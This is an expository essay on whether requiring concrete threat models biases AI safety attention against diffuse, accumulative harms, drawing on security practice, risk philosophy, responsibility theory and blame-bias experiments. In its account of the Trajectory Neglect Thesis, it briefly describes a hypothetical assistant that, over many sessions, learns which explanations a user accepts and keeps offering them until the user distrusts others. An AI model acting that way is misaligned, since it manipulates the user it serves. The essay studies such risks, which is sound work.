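# Do demands for concrete threat models bias attention against diffuse harms?

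## What a concrete threat model is, and what the charge of bias says

A threat model is a stated account of what could cause a harm, through which steps, and with what result. The term comes from computer security, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have adopted it. Anyone who warns of an AI risk is likely to hear that they must supply a threat model before others will act, and some developers, including OpenAI, have written conditions of this sort into their safety policies. A concreteness requirement is a rule or habit of taking a risk seriously only once someone has specified it in some stated respect. Defenders say that research cannot start without such a requirement, while critics say that it favours certain kinds of harm over others, whatever their size.

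Two invented cases show the difference the critics have in mind. In one, a person with some training in biology uses an AI model to work out how to grow a pathogen, then releases it, and people die in the outbreak. In the other, hospitals, courts, banks and ministries come to rely on AI advice over twenty years. Each office has good reasons to do so, because the advice is cheap and usually right. The staff who could check it retire, and the offices don't train successors because they would have so little to do. Eventually nobody can tell when the advice is wrong, and mistakes that a clerk would have caught in the first year affect thousands of decisions.

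The outbreak is a discrete harm, meaning it happens in an identifiable event that investigators can trace to a cause. The loss of the ability to check is a diffuse harm, the sum of small contributions spread over many actors, victims or years. Many real harms fall between the two.

### From computer security to AI safety

In computer security, a threat model includes an attacker. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, wrote that the word "security" has no meaning unless one also knows the answer to questions such as "Secure from whom?" His method puts the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it on the branches. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), written for engineers who draft the internet's technical standards, similarly defines a threat model by the capabilities available to an attacker. Its model of the internet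 assumes that the attacker controls nearly all of the channel between two computers and can read, remove or forge any message on it, but has not broken into either computer.

That second assumption deliberately leaves out a great deal. Rescorla and Korver give a threat model two purposes, to identify the threats that matter and to "rule some threats explicitly out of scope". In *The Internet Threat Model*, from a 2001 book on internet security, Rescorla had explained that designers who try to counter every possible threat end in "complete deadlock" and never produce a system. He added that designers conventionally set aside denial-of-service attacks, which shut a service down by overloading it or cutting it off, because such attacks are extraordinarily hard to prevent. He was explicit that this did not make them unimportant. A threat can therefore fall outside a threat model for reasons unrelated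 to its size.

Some security engineers came to think that the 2003 model left out too much. Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, pointed to services whose interests do not align with those of their users, and to the large central stores of personal data that had grown up since 2003. One example is the encryption of lookups in the system that translates website names into network addresses. Encryption protects each user from eavesdroppers, but browsers introduced it by sending lookups to a few global providers instead of the many scattered servers that had handled them before. Each step improves security by the standard of the 2003 model, but together the steps create a small number of very attractive targets. The draft expired without adoption, and Arkko and Farrell left open whether it should be published as a standards document, so it reflects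 a concern within the profession rather than a settled view.

AI safety researchers kept the term but used it more loosely, so that a threat model no longer needed an attacker. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides, the DeepMind researcher Shah describes a threat model as having two parts: a development model, which explains how people come to build very powerful AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to catastrophe. Shah thought that the field did not yet have compelling examples. The familiar story of a machine that maximises some goal at humanity's expense had a risk model but no development model, while stories that began from real training methods had a development model but no risk model. The purpose of threat models had changed too. *Threat Model Literature Review*, from DeepMind's safety team, judged published threat models by how well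 they helped the team think up and rank research projects. That is a reasonable test for a research group, but a risk can be large without giving a machine learning laboratory a project to work on.

When the danger is a human user, "threat model" means nearly what it means in security. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across most tasks, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. To model threats from misuse, they consider what a system can do, what kinds of people might exploit it, and what those people would do with it.

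### Four demands inside one requirement

"Be concrete" can mean at least four things, and a risk may satisfy some but not others. The actor demand requires saying who, or which system, would do the harm. The pathway demand requires the causal steps from the technology to the harm. The event demand requires an incident that can be dated and in which the harm occurs, and the measurement demand requires a test or quantity that tracks the risk.

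| Demand | A weapon built with AI help | Slow reliance on AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Met: the person who builds it, with the model's help | Not met: thousands of offices, each acting sensibly |
| Pathway | Met: instructions, production, release, spread | Met in outline: reliance, lost skill, uncaught error |
| Event | Met: the day of the release | Not met: no day on which checking stopped |
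| Measurement | Largely met: tests of what the model can do | Possible but slow: plant errors in the advice each year and count how many the staff catch |

The available measurements are indirect even for the weapon. Shah and colleagues describe sets of tasks that stand in for the dangerous capability, with a score above which the developer treats misuse as possible. Such a test measures what a model can do, and the developer has to infer the danger from that. Still, a laboratory can run it in days, whereas the planted-error test would need many institutions to cooperate and several years of results to show a trend.

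Diffuse harms can have a threat model, though critics and defenders alike sometimes write as if they could not, which is why the pathway row matters most for the argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart for the gradual loss of human control, based on the argument that humanity could lose its influence bit by bit as AI takes over economic roles. In the flowchart, AI systems with general abilities come into wide use and displace people from paid work, and people can no longer afford what they need to live. The slot for an event contains "AI displaces human labour", which is a process that takes years and that no one could date. The causal chain is still clear enough to show where one might intervene. Here the interventions fall late in the chain, since few people want to prevent the capable AI at the start of it.

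A person worried about a diffuse harm can, with effort, describe a pathway to it, but can't name a culprit or a date, because diffuse harms by their nature have neither. The charge of bias is therefore strongest against demands for a specific actor or event, weaker against demands for measurement, and weakest against demands for a pathway.

### The charge in its authors' words

The charge began as a complaint about how people classify AI risks. By 2019 people commonly divided them into misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to "the last step in a causal chain", the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. They said both imply that the harm would probably not have happened if one agent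 had behaved differently. In many situations, they argued, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk, because the risk comes from incentives and surroundings. They called this a structural perspective, and compared it to asking how a slope became steep enough for an avalanche instead of what set the avalanche off.

One of their examples is Europe's railways before the First World War. On one prominent and still debated interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped start and widen the war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Their AI example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash,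 and that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

These examples support a narrower point than the charge of bias needs. A crash and a war are both events, and nobody overlooked either. Zwetsloot and Dafoe show that people who look for a culprit may misread the cause of a harm they have already noticed, and so choose the wrong remedy. Whether people also miss harms that never produce a crash is a separate question, and the article gives only one sentence to examples of such harms (monopolies, displaced workers, the erosion of privacy). Because structural risk concerns a harm's origin and diffuseness its form, evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

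Neglected structural risks are also hard to count. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, points out that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, including misuse and accidents, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In a later comment under the post, its author called sorting risks this way mostly a confusing abstraction, since things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk on research done at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed that the field stop dividing risks by who or what is to blame. He noticed that every speaker at the same event had sorted AI risk into at least misuse (humans using AI to do bad things) and misalignment (AI doing bad things on its own), and he asked what would happen if the field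 stopped doing this.

Shah and colleagues, who include Dafoe, later kept this sorting and added to it. They list misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and describe the last as harms for which "no single agent is at fault". They leave structural risks out of scope because, they write, each often needs its own approach, and an AI developer is badly placed to deal with risks that often call for new norms or institutions. They still expect some of their technical work to help. Their reasons for the exclusion resemble the one Rescorla gave for setting denial-of-service attacks aside, and they are fair reasons for a technical plan at one company. The exclusion becomes a problem for everyone else only if no other body takes up these risks.

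Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a version of the charge about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions slowly weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Her best evidence that the usual framing excludes accumulative risks is the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of a catastrophe as one decisive event "rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum". A reader who adopts that definition would rule out an accumulating harm before looking at the evidence for it.

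She illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. AI-driven manipulation has ruined public debate, attackers can break in through household devices, surveillance has reduced trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Under ordinary conditions in 2030, the same blackout might have been a brief disruption. In 2040, markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

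This scenario is less diffuse than it may seem, because it ends in an event with a date and an attacker. An analyst who asked for a concrete threat model could write down the cyberattack and stop there, but would miss why the attack was fatal. The slow reliance on AI advice is a harder case, since it may never produce a trigger. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that accumulating effects are too complex to track, which amounts to the demand for measurement. She answers that this complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring systems that would detect critical thresholds and early warning signs. This is a plan for what to build, but it does not yet meet the demand. She acknowledges that such systems need significant development, and she leaves the question of where the thresholds lie to other work.

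Other writers have adopted her terms. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses them to suggest, tentatively, that accumulative risk drops out of AI safety debates because of how the participants picture the mechanism that sets off a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a long survey, uses "decisive" and "accumulative" as headings for systemic risks. Going by its table of contents, it gives about twelve pages to accumulative risks (including mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge), about one to decisive systemic risks, and about thirty-four to misuse and misalignment together. One survey cannot show how a whole field divides its attention, but this one does cover accumulative risks at some length.

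The most recent and most careful statement of the charge is the Trajectory Neglect Thesis, which Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) put forward in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. It holds that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use when safety assessments give priority to vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. In the paper's example, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who reads only one finds nothing wrong with it. But over many sessions the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep offering them, until the user finds it harder to consider others.

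Li and colleagues give three reasons why diffuse harms escape notice. The first is salience. A catastrophe is easy to picture and a dangerous answer can be copied and inspected, while a slow change in someone's judgement leaves no equally clear record. The second is attribution. If a user grows lonelier while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the loneliness, the user may have turned to it because they were lonely, or both. Li and colleagues cite a four-week trial of chatbot use that found no significant effect of the conditions researchers had assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but because the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, the trial could not show the direction of causation. The third is measurement, because researchers studying gradual change must first decide what outcome to look for, over what period and against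 what baseline.

These obstacles correspond closely to three of the four demands. Low salience makes it hard to meet the demand for an event, weak attribution the demand for an actor, and the measurement problem the demand for measurement. Li and colleagues name no comparable obstacle to describing a pathway, and they sketch several pathways themselves.

They do not rank accumulating harms above existential threats or assume that the two are equally severe. Nor do they treat every change in a user as damage, and they mention studies in which AI companions left people feeling less lonely for a time. They write that an assessor has to specify an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to AI use, which is itself a demand for concreteness, though it doesn't require naming a culprit or a date. They reject only the inference that a system is safe for years of daily use because testers found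 no unacceptable answer in a sample.

Their account of attention is more an argument than a finding. It is plausible that an organisation can more easily reproduce a failure with a clear record and assign it to a team, and that a concern needing years of observation is harder to fit into the same workflow. But the paper gives no counts of projects, papers or budgets to show that this happens.

### Three claims that evidence could settle

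Neither Zwetsloot and Dafoe nor Li and colleagues object to threat modelling itself. Using their complaints to argue against requiring concrete threat models depends on three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two were true.

1. People who apply the requirement reject diffuse harms more often than discrete harms of equal expected size.
2. Attention and money follow the requirement.
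3. Diffuse harms suffer neglect as a result.

Expected size means the probability of a harm multiplied by its magnitude. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that would kill a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. So does a change that gives each of 100 million people an additional one-in-100,000 chance of dying. If screeners regularly accept warnings about risks of the first sort and reject warnings about the second, the first claim holds. A higher rejection rate for diffuse harms wouldn't be enough to prove it, because those warnings may be mistaken more often, and a good screen would then reject more of them.

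The second claim could be false even if the first is true. A safety team at an AI company may insist on named actors and datable events while legislators, trade unions and university departments work on jobs, surveillance and misinformation without asking for a threat model. Kasirzadeh herself describes a large literature on the social risks of AI that has developed separately from the work on existential risk. Neglect of these harms within AI safety would then reflect how work is divided between fields.

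The third claim is causal, and there is a serious alternative explanation. Diffuse harms may go unaddressed because no single developer or government can do much about them alone, which is close to the reason Shah and colleagues give for leaving structural risks out of their plan. If that is the main cause, relaxing the demand for concreteness would add more of these harms to lists of recognised risks but do little to reduce them.

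## The argument in theory: when a screening rule is biased and when it is right to be strict

Much like a medical screening test, a concreteness requirement sorts warnings about AI into those that deserve further attention and those that don't. It can raise a false alarm by accepting a warning about a risk that isn't real, or miss a risk by rejecting a warning about a real one. Whether the requirement is biased against diffuse harms depends on how often it makes each error, how many of the warnings are true, and how much harm each error does.

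### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a research funder receives 100 warnings, 50 about discrete harms and 50 about diffuse ones. In each group, 10 of the risks are real, and all the real risks would do equal damage. The funder asks each applicant to name an actor and an event. Among the discrete risks, this rule accepts 90 percent of the real ones and 30 percent of the false ones, since a false story can also include an attacker and a date. Among the diffuse risks, it accepts 40 percent of the real ones and 10 percent of the false ones. The last column of the table shows a looser rule, which accepts 80 percent of the real diffuse risks and 50 percent of the false ones.

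| | Discrete risks | Diffuse risks, same rule | Diffuse risks, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risks among the 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Real risks accepted | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Real risks missed | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| False alarms | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| Real share of accepted risks | 9 of 21 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 28 |

A critic would point out that the funder missed six real diffuse risks but only one real discrete risk. One in seven of the diffuse warnings it rejected was true, compared with one in 29 of the discrete ones. A defender would point out that half of the diffuse warnings the funder accepted were true, a slightly higher share than the 9 out of 21 for discrete warnings. Both descriptions of the rule are accurate, so neither can settle whether it is fair.

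The looser rule finds four more real diffuse risks and adds 16 false alarms, or four false alarms for each extra real risk. The funder should switch to the looser rule if missing a real risk is more than four times as bad as pursuing a false one, which is easily true when the harm is large enough.

Now suppose that only 4 percent of the diffuse risks are real, or two out of 50. On average, the strict rule finds 0.8 of them and raises 4.8 false alarms, while the looser rule finds 1.6 and raises 24. The looser rule therefore adds 24 false alarms for each extra real risk it finds. Both rules are as accurate as before, and only the base rate, the share of warnings that are true before screening, has changed. A funder with a small staff could reasonably stay strict.

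A rule can therefore reject diffuse risks more often, and miss more of the real ones, even if the funder has made no mistake. The funder is biased if it would accept four false alarms to catch one more discrete risk, but not to catch one more diffuse risk that would do equal damage. To prove this bias, a critic needs to know the base rates and how bad each kind of error is. Base rates are especially hard to learn for diffuse harms. If a screener dismisses a warning about an attack and the attack happens, the mistake is obvious, but a slow decline may continue for years before anyone connects it with the warning. A record of past warnings would help if it included the mistaken ones.

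### How sure to be depends on the cost of being wrong

The funder faces what philosophers of science call inductive risk, Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, people would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, but could accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

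The same reasoning gives a formula for when to accept a warning. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, *M* the loss from missing a real risk and *F* the loss from a false alarm. The average loss is *p* × *M* from rejecting the warning and (1 − *p*) × *F* from accepting it. Accepting is better when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the loss from a missed risk is four times the loss from a false alarm, the threshold is 20 percent. At 24 times it is 4 percent, and at 999 times it is 0.1 percent.

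The formula has no term for a culprit or a date, so whether a harm is diffuse matters only if it changes one of the three quantities. There is reason to think it sometimes does. A slow harm may leave time to correct course after a mistaken rejection, which lowers *M* and justifies a stricter bar. An investigation that takes ten years instead of a week raises *F*, which also justifies a stricter bar. But people can use the extra time to correct course only if somebody is watching for the harm. When offices come to rely on AI advice, part of the harm is losing the people who would have noticed it.

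Rudner expected the objection that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability. Jeffrey (1956) disagreed, arguing that if accepting or rejecting hypotheses requires value judgements, then it is not part of a scientist's job. The dispute matters less for screening than for science in general, because a funder or a safety team can't just report a probability. It has to assign people to some problems and not others.

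Value judgements also enter before anyone has a probability to report. Douglas showed this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* with studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. A company's toxicologists had fed dioxin to rats for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Pathologists evaluated the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990, seven experts could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Pathologists miss risks if they count every doubtful growth as harmless and raise false alarms if they count them all as cancer. A regulator who receives only the totals cannot see how they classified the doubtful growths.

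Douglas also pointed out that with any given test, one can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Reducing both requires a better test, which may be expensive. A two-year cancer study with 200 rats, 50 at each of three doses and 50 unexposed, cost roughly $3 million. A study of that size cannot detect an increase of one cancer per hundred rats, so the lowest dose may look safe even if it causes harm.

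This is a serious problem for diffuse harms, many of which are small effects on large populations. In a city of a million people, one extra cancer per hundred people would mean 10,000 cases. A demand for statistically significant measurements would exclude such a harm however large its total, unless someone paid for a much larger study. Regulators have avoided this problem for some chemicals. According to Douglas, American agencies assumed that any dose of a chemical that damages DNA carries some risk, and they set the acceptable lifetime risk of cancer at one in a million, far below what an animal study could detect. They relied on a known mechanism and extrapolated from higher doses, which means they accepted a pathway where they could not observe the harm directly.

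### "Big bang, low bar"

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, applied the point about stakes to AI, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Without arguing that doomsday was likely, Price objected that the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss it with anything like the certainty that such a large risk requires, and that they had failed to ask how likely they were to be mistaken.

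Price compared the risk with two others. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told the investigating commission that they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. In an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that the NASA engineers he had surveyed put the risk nearer one in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggested that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could threaten the whole species. By that standard, people who want to set the concern aside carry a far heavier burden of proof than those who raise it. He borrowed Douglas's comparison of an emergency room, which accepts many false alarms so as not to miss a heart attack, with a criminal court, which lets some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent.

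The obvious objection is known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are very large, then anyone can block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price called this a reasonable point but answered that in practice one has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities experts have given for AI are far from tiny.

His second answer is only as reliable as those probabilities. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects that a probability can be only a guess, and that a policymaker who acts on one must be able to explain it to the public. Price's reply to a similar worry was that risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is true, but it doesn't help a screener decide which rough judgements to trust. Asking experts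 to explain their probabilities is a modest form of the pathway demand, and it seems fair even when the stakes are very high.

The slogan supports attention to diffuse harms less than it first seems to. Although Price's examples are all events (an iceberg, a shuttle and air crashes), his principle concerns size, so a diffuse harm with the same expected total would deserve the same low bar. But the editors he criticised wanted more attention for the harms AI is already causing, and his argument sets the lowest bar for sudden extinction. Price wanted people to work on both. Anyone who uses his argument for a diffuse harm has to show that the total is large and answer the Pascal's mugging objection, because a small effect multiplied by eight billion people can produce an alarming number from very weak evidence.

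### Why a detailed story is less likely than a vague one

A concrete threat model has another drawback. The probability that two things both happen can never exceed the probability of either one, so each detail added to a story lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged. Yet psychologists have found that people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely.

Someone who claims that reliance on AI advice will cause serious harm in hospitals within twenty years might be asked for a pathway. They might answer that hospitals will come to depend on the advice, the staff who can check it will retire, nobody will train successors, and a wrong rule about doses will then go unnoticed for a year. If these four steps have probabilities of 80, 70, 60 and 30 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of about 10 percent, even though three of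 the four steps are more likely than not.

That 10 percent is a lower bound on the risk, because the hospitals could also be harmed by misread scans or by a fault nobody has thought of. An estimate of the whole risk would have to combine all the routes, including the unknown ones. If a harm has ten independent routes, each with a 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 18 percent. A screener who considers the routes one at a time and accepts only those with at least a 5 percent chance would reject all ten and miss a risk well above that threshold.

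The mistake probably does more damage to warnings about diffuse harms, because a harm with thousands of contributors can often come about in many ways. This is a guess about typical cases. Discrete harms can also have many routes, since there are many possible attackers and weapons, and the arithmetic is the same for both kinds.

Asking for a pathway is still useful. A detailed story is less probable than the general claim it illustrates, but being able to tell one can be evidence for that claim, because it shows that the harm could happen by known means and lets critics examine each step. If many capable people look for a pathway and find none, that counts against the risk. It is a mistake to treat the probability of one story as the probability of the harm. A screener can avoid this by using the story to test whether the harm is possible and separately estimating how likely the harm is.

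### Small effects on many people

The reasoning about large numbers that supports Price's low bar also applies to small harms. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that people are wrong to ignore tiny chances when the stakes are very high or the chance is taken very many times. If engineers ignored every one-in-a-million daily chance that a component would fail catastrophically, there would soon be a disaster, because there are many reactors and each has many components. He thought it a similar mistake to ignore tiny effects on very many people. In one of his examples, a commuter drives instead of taking the bus and delays a thousand others by two seconds each. Nobody would complain about so short a delay, but the total is more than half an hour, which is probably more than the driver saved.

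In Parfit's best-known case, a thousand torturers each begin with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit wrote that it would be absurd to conclude that nobody is doing wrong.

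Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, connected Parfit's argument to the explosion at Chernobyl and the toxic leak at Bhopal. Besides the people who died or fell ill, many others allegedly suffered effects too slight for them to perceive. Both disasters happened at a specific place and time, but part of the harm they did was diffuse. An investigator who counts only identifiable victims will therefore underestimate the harm done by even a discrete event.

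Parfit also suggested why these harms are easy to overlook. Until the twentieth century, most people lived in small communities, where anyone who did a great deal of harm did it to somebody who could complain. Asking who had a grievance against whom was then a reasonable test for serious harm, and the actor demand resembles it. The test stops being reliable once each person's acts can have small effects on millions of people.

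### Caused by everyone, the fault of no one

Parfit held that each of his torturers acts very wrongly, so their case does not show that a serious harm can occur without anyone being culpable. He discussed a case of harm with no culprits in *What We Together Do* (1988), a later draft that withdrew part of his earlier view. Two people cannot easily communicate. The best result requires both to change what they are doing, but if only one of them changes, things get worse. Each may therefore be doing the best he can given what the other does. Parfit wrote that each then acts rightly, although together they act wrongly, and that a group of blameless people cannot deserve blame, because only individuals can.

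The offices that rely on AI advice fall between these cases. A hospital that keeps its own checkers will catch some of its own errors, so its choice makes a difference, as it does for the drivers in Parfit's 1988 draft who fail to repair their exhaust purifiers. But in the first few years a hospital manager may contribute to the harm without being at fault for it, because the manager has no reason to expect that other hospitals will stop training checkers too, or that in twenty years there will be nobody left to hire.

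The political theorist Dennis Thompson studied the same difficulty inside governments and companies. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* he called it the problem of many hands, which arises when so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) separates two conditions for being morally responsible for an outcome. The person's act or omission must be one of its causes, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Someone can meet the first condition but not the second, as the hospital manager does.

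Thompson held that ignorance is no excuse when it results from negligence, and that an executive should foresee the kinds of mistake that are common in large organisations. He also rejected the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it worked for one person, it would work for everyone else in turn, and no one would be responsible for anything. But he thought that even after an investigator has assigned all the blame that individuals deserve, the damage is often far greater than their faults can account for.

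Braham and van Hees build on Thompson's idea by distinguishing two situations that it can cover. In a responsibility void, people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. An investigator could partly satisfy the actor demand in a fragmented case by listing who is responsible for each feature, but would have nobody to list in a void.

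More information will not always show who is responsible for a diffuse harm. *Pharmaceutical Pollution from Human Use and the Polluter Pays Principle* considers drugs that enter the water after patients have used them. If polluters are to pay in proportion to what they pollute, someone has to divide the harm among manufacturers, the agencies that authorise the drugs, doctors and patients. Even a complete record of what they all did would not settle which contributions should count. A screener who waits for a full attribution may be waiting for a decision about fairness rather than for more evidence.

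Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, proposed an alternative to what she called the liability model for thinking about such harms. Under that model, which comes from legal reasoning, one looks for particular agents whose voluntary actions caused the harm, and treats the harm as "a discrete, bounded event that breaks away from the ongoing normal ...". This nearly combines the actor demand with the event demand. Young thought the model unsuited to harms in which the normal flow is itself the problem.

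Young's main example was clothing made in sweatshops. One American retailer dealt with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and between the retailer and a factory there could be an importer, an exporter, a contractor and several subcontractors. A factory owner who underpays workers may be breaking the law, and Young wanted such owners punished. But many owners were close to insolvency and under pressure from the firms above them, and for each factory that closed, two more were likely to open elsewhere. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, including people who have done nothing blameworthy. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together.

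Barry and Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, replied that Young had made the liability model too narrow. If two fires join and burn down a house, courts can hold both people who lit them liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. Under a broader idea of causal contribution, companies that buy from sweatshops could also be liable, along with some of their customers. Barry and Ferracioli also worried that people have less reason to act now if they know that nobody will blame them later for failing to act.

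Barry and Ferracioli's defence of blame partly supports the critics of concreteness requirements. They suggested that sweatshops get more public attention than severe poverty partly because people can attribute sweatshop conditions to identifiable companies that appear to have behaved badly. They offered no data, so this is an informed impression. If it is correct, a harm with an identifiable culprit attracts more attention for reasons that have little to do with its size.

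Their legal point means that some diffuse harms will have more culprits than Young supposed, but not that every harm will have one. In the hospital case, an investigator might still find that each manager acted reasonably on what he knew, even though the pathway from reliance to lost skill to uncaught error would be clear. Rejecting the warning because it fails the actor demand would confuse a question about blame with one about causes.

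### A remedy still needs someone to act

The best defence of the actor demand is practical. Saying that everyone shares responsibility for a harm does not stop it, and Thompson warned that if everyone is responsible, nobody is likely to act. Young left this problem partly open. She recognised that people contribute to more unjust processes than they could work to change, but in the 2005 paper she postponed the question of how they should choose which ones to work on.

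Thompson argued that the official inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001 made weaker proposals because it avoided naming people. The commission said it did not aim to assign individual blame, and it explained the failure partly as one of imagination. Where it wrote that agencies had not shared information, it often did not identify who should have shared it. Thompson thought a reformer needs to know which offices failed and what the people in them could have done. He wanted this information used to redesign the jobs, which did not require punishing the people who had held them.

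Thompson called his own solution prospective design responsibility. After a failure, someone appoints specific people to oversee an organisation's structure and to change it or recommend changes, so that everyone will know whom to blame if they neglect this duty. These people need both independence and detailed knowledge, which can conflict because those who know an industry best have often worked in it. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the American government split up an agency that had been responsible for both promoting and regulating drilling. Thompson noted the irony of adding more people to solve a problem of too many hands, though the new people would have clearer duties.

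The actor demand therefore contains two questions: who caused a harm that has already happened, and who should act when a group needs to achieve something together. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* distinguishes these as the backward-looking and forward-looking versions of the problem of many hands. If people slowly lose the ability to check AI advice, we may never be able to say usefully who caused the loss, but we might already be able to say who could prevent it. A health ministry could require hospitals to keep some trained checkers, and an inspectorate could run the planted-error test and publish the results.

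A screener can fairly ask anyone who brings a warning which person or body could reduce the harm. If no one can think of one, that may be a good reason to spend the next grant on something else, but it is not a reason to think the harm is unlikely.

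## Experiments on how people weigh harms with and without a culprit

To screen warnings fairly, a reviewer has to judge how large and how likely a harm is without being swayed by whether anyone is to blame for it. Psychologists have tested whether people can do this. Most participants were members of the public, and most of the harms had nothing to do with AI, so the results are indirect evidence about safety teams and research funders. But the experiments test several of the mental habits that critics of concreteness requirements have in mind.

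### The same damage, with and without a wrongdoer

Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, tested whether people see deliberate harm as larger than unintended harm when the losses are identical. In one of their studies, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment reduced his employees' pay. Some read that he had done it on purpose, to make them work harder for future profits, and others read that he had made a mistake. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, the first group rated the harm to the employees 39 percent higher.

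People who thought the deliberate pay cut was worse may have predicted the employees' feelings correctly, because being cheated by an employer may hurt in ways that a smaller pay packet alone does not. Gray and Wegner (2008) tested a similar idea with electric shocks in *The Sting of Intentional Pain*. Each participant had a partner, secretly a member of the research team, who chose whether to give a shock, and a machine sometimes reversed the choice. The participant always knew both the partner's choice and whether a shock was coming. Discover magazine reported that the 43 participants rated the shocks their partner had chosen at 3.62 on a seven-point scale of pain, and those the partner had tried to avoid at 3.00.

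Another of Ames and Fiske's studies avoids this problem because the question had a correct answer. They told 55 people about a town with a water shortage, then briefly showed them a list of losses totaling $2,862, such as $80 to replace medical supplies and $600 worth of crops. People who thought the shortage had an innocent cause estimated the total at $2,753 on average, while those who had read that a man deliberately diverted the river estimated it at $5,120, or 79 percent too much. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, a press release from the journal's publisher, adds that people still overestimated when the researchers paid them to be accurate. They also overestimated when they could propose punitive damages separately, and so did not need to inflate the losses to punish the man.

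Published accounts differ on what the innocent cause was. Scientific American described it as an accidental diversion of the river, while the press release and a blog summary, *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), describe a lack of rain. If the cause was a lack of rain, the study compared a harm that had a culprit with one that had none, which is close to the comparison critics need. But it would not show how people judge a man who diverts the river by mistake. Many AI harms are similarly unintended, including accidents that investigators can easily trace to a particular company. An effect of malice would favour warnings about terrorists and criminals over warnings about any other harm, discrete or diffuse.

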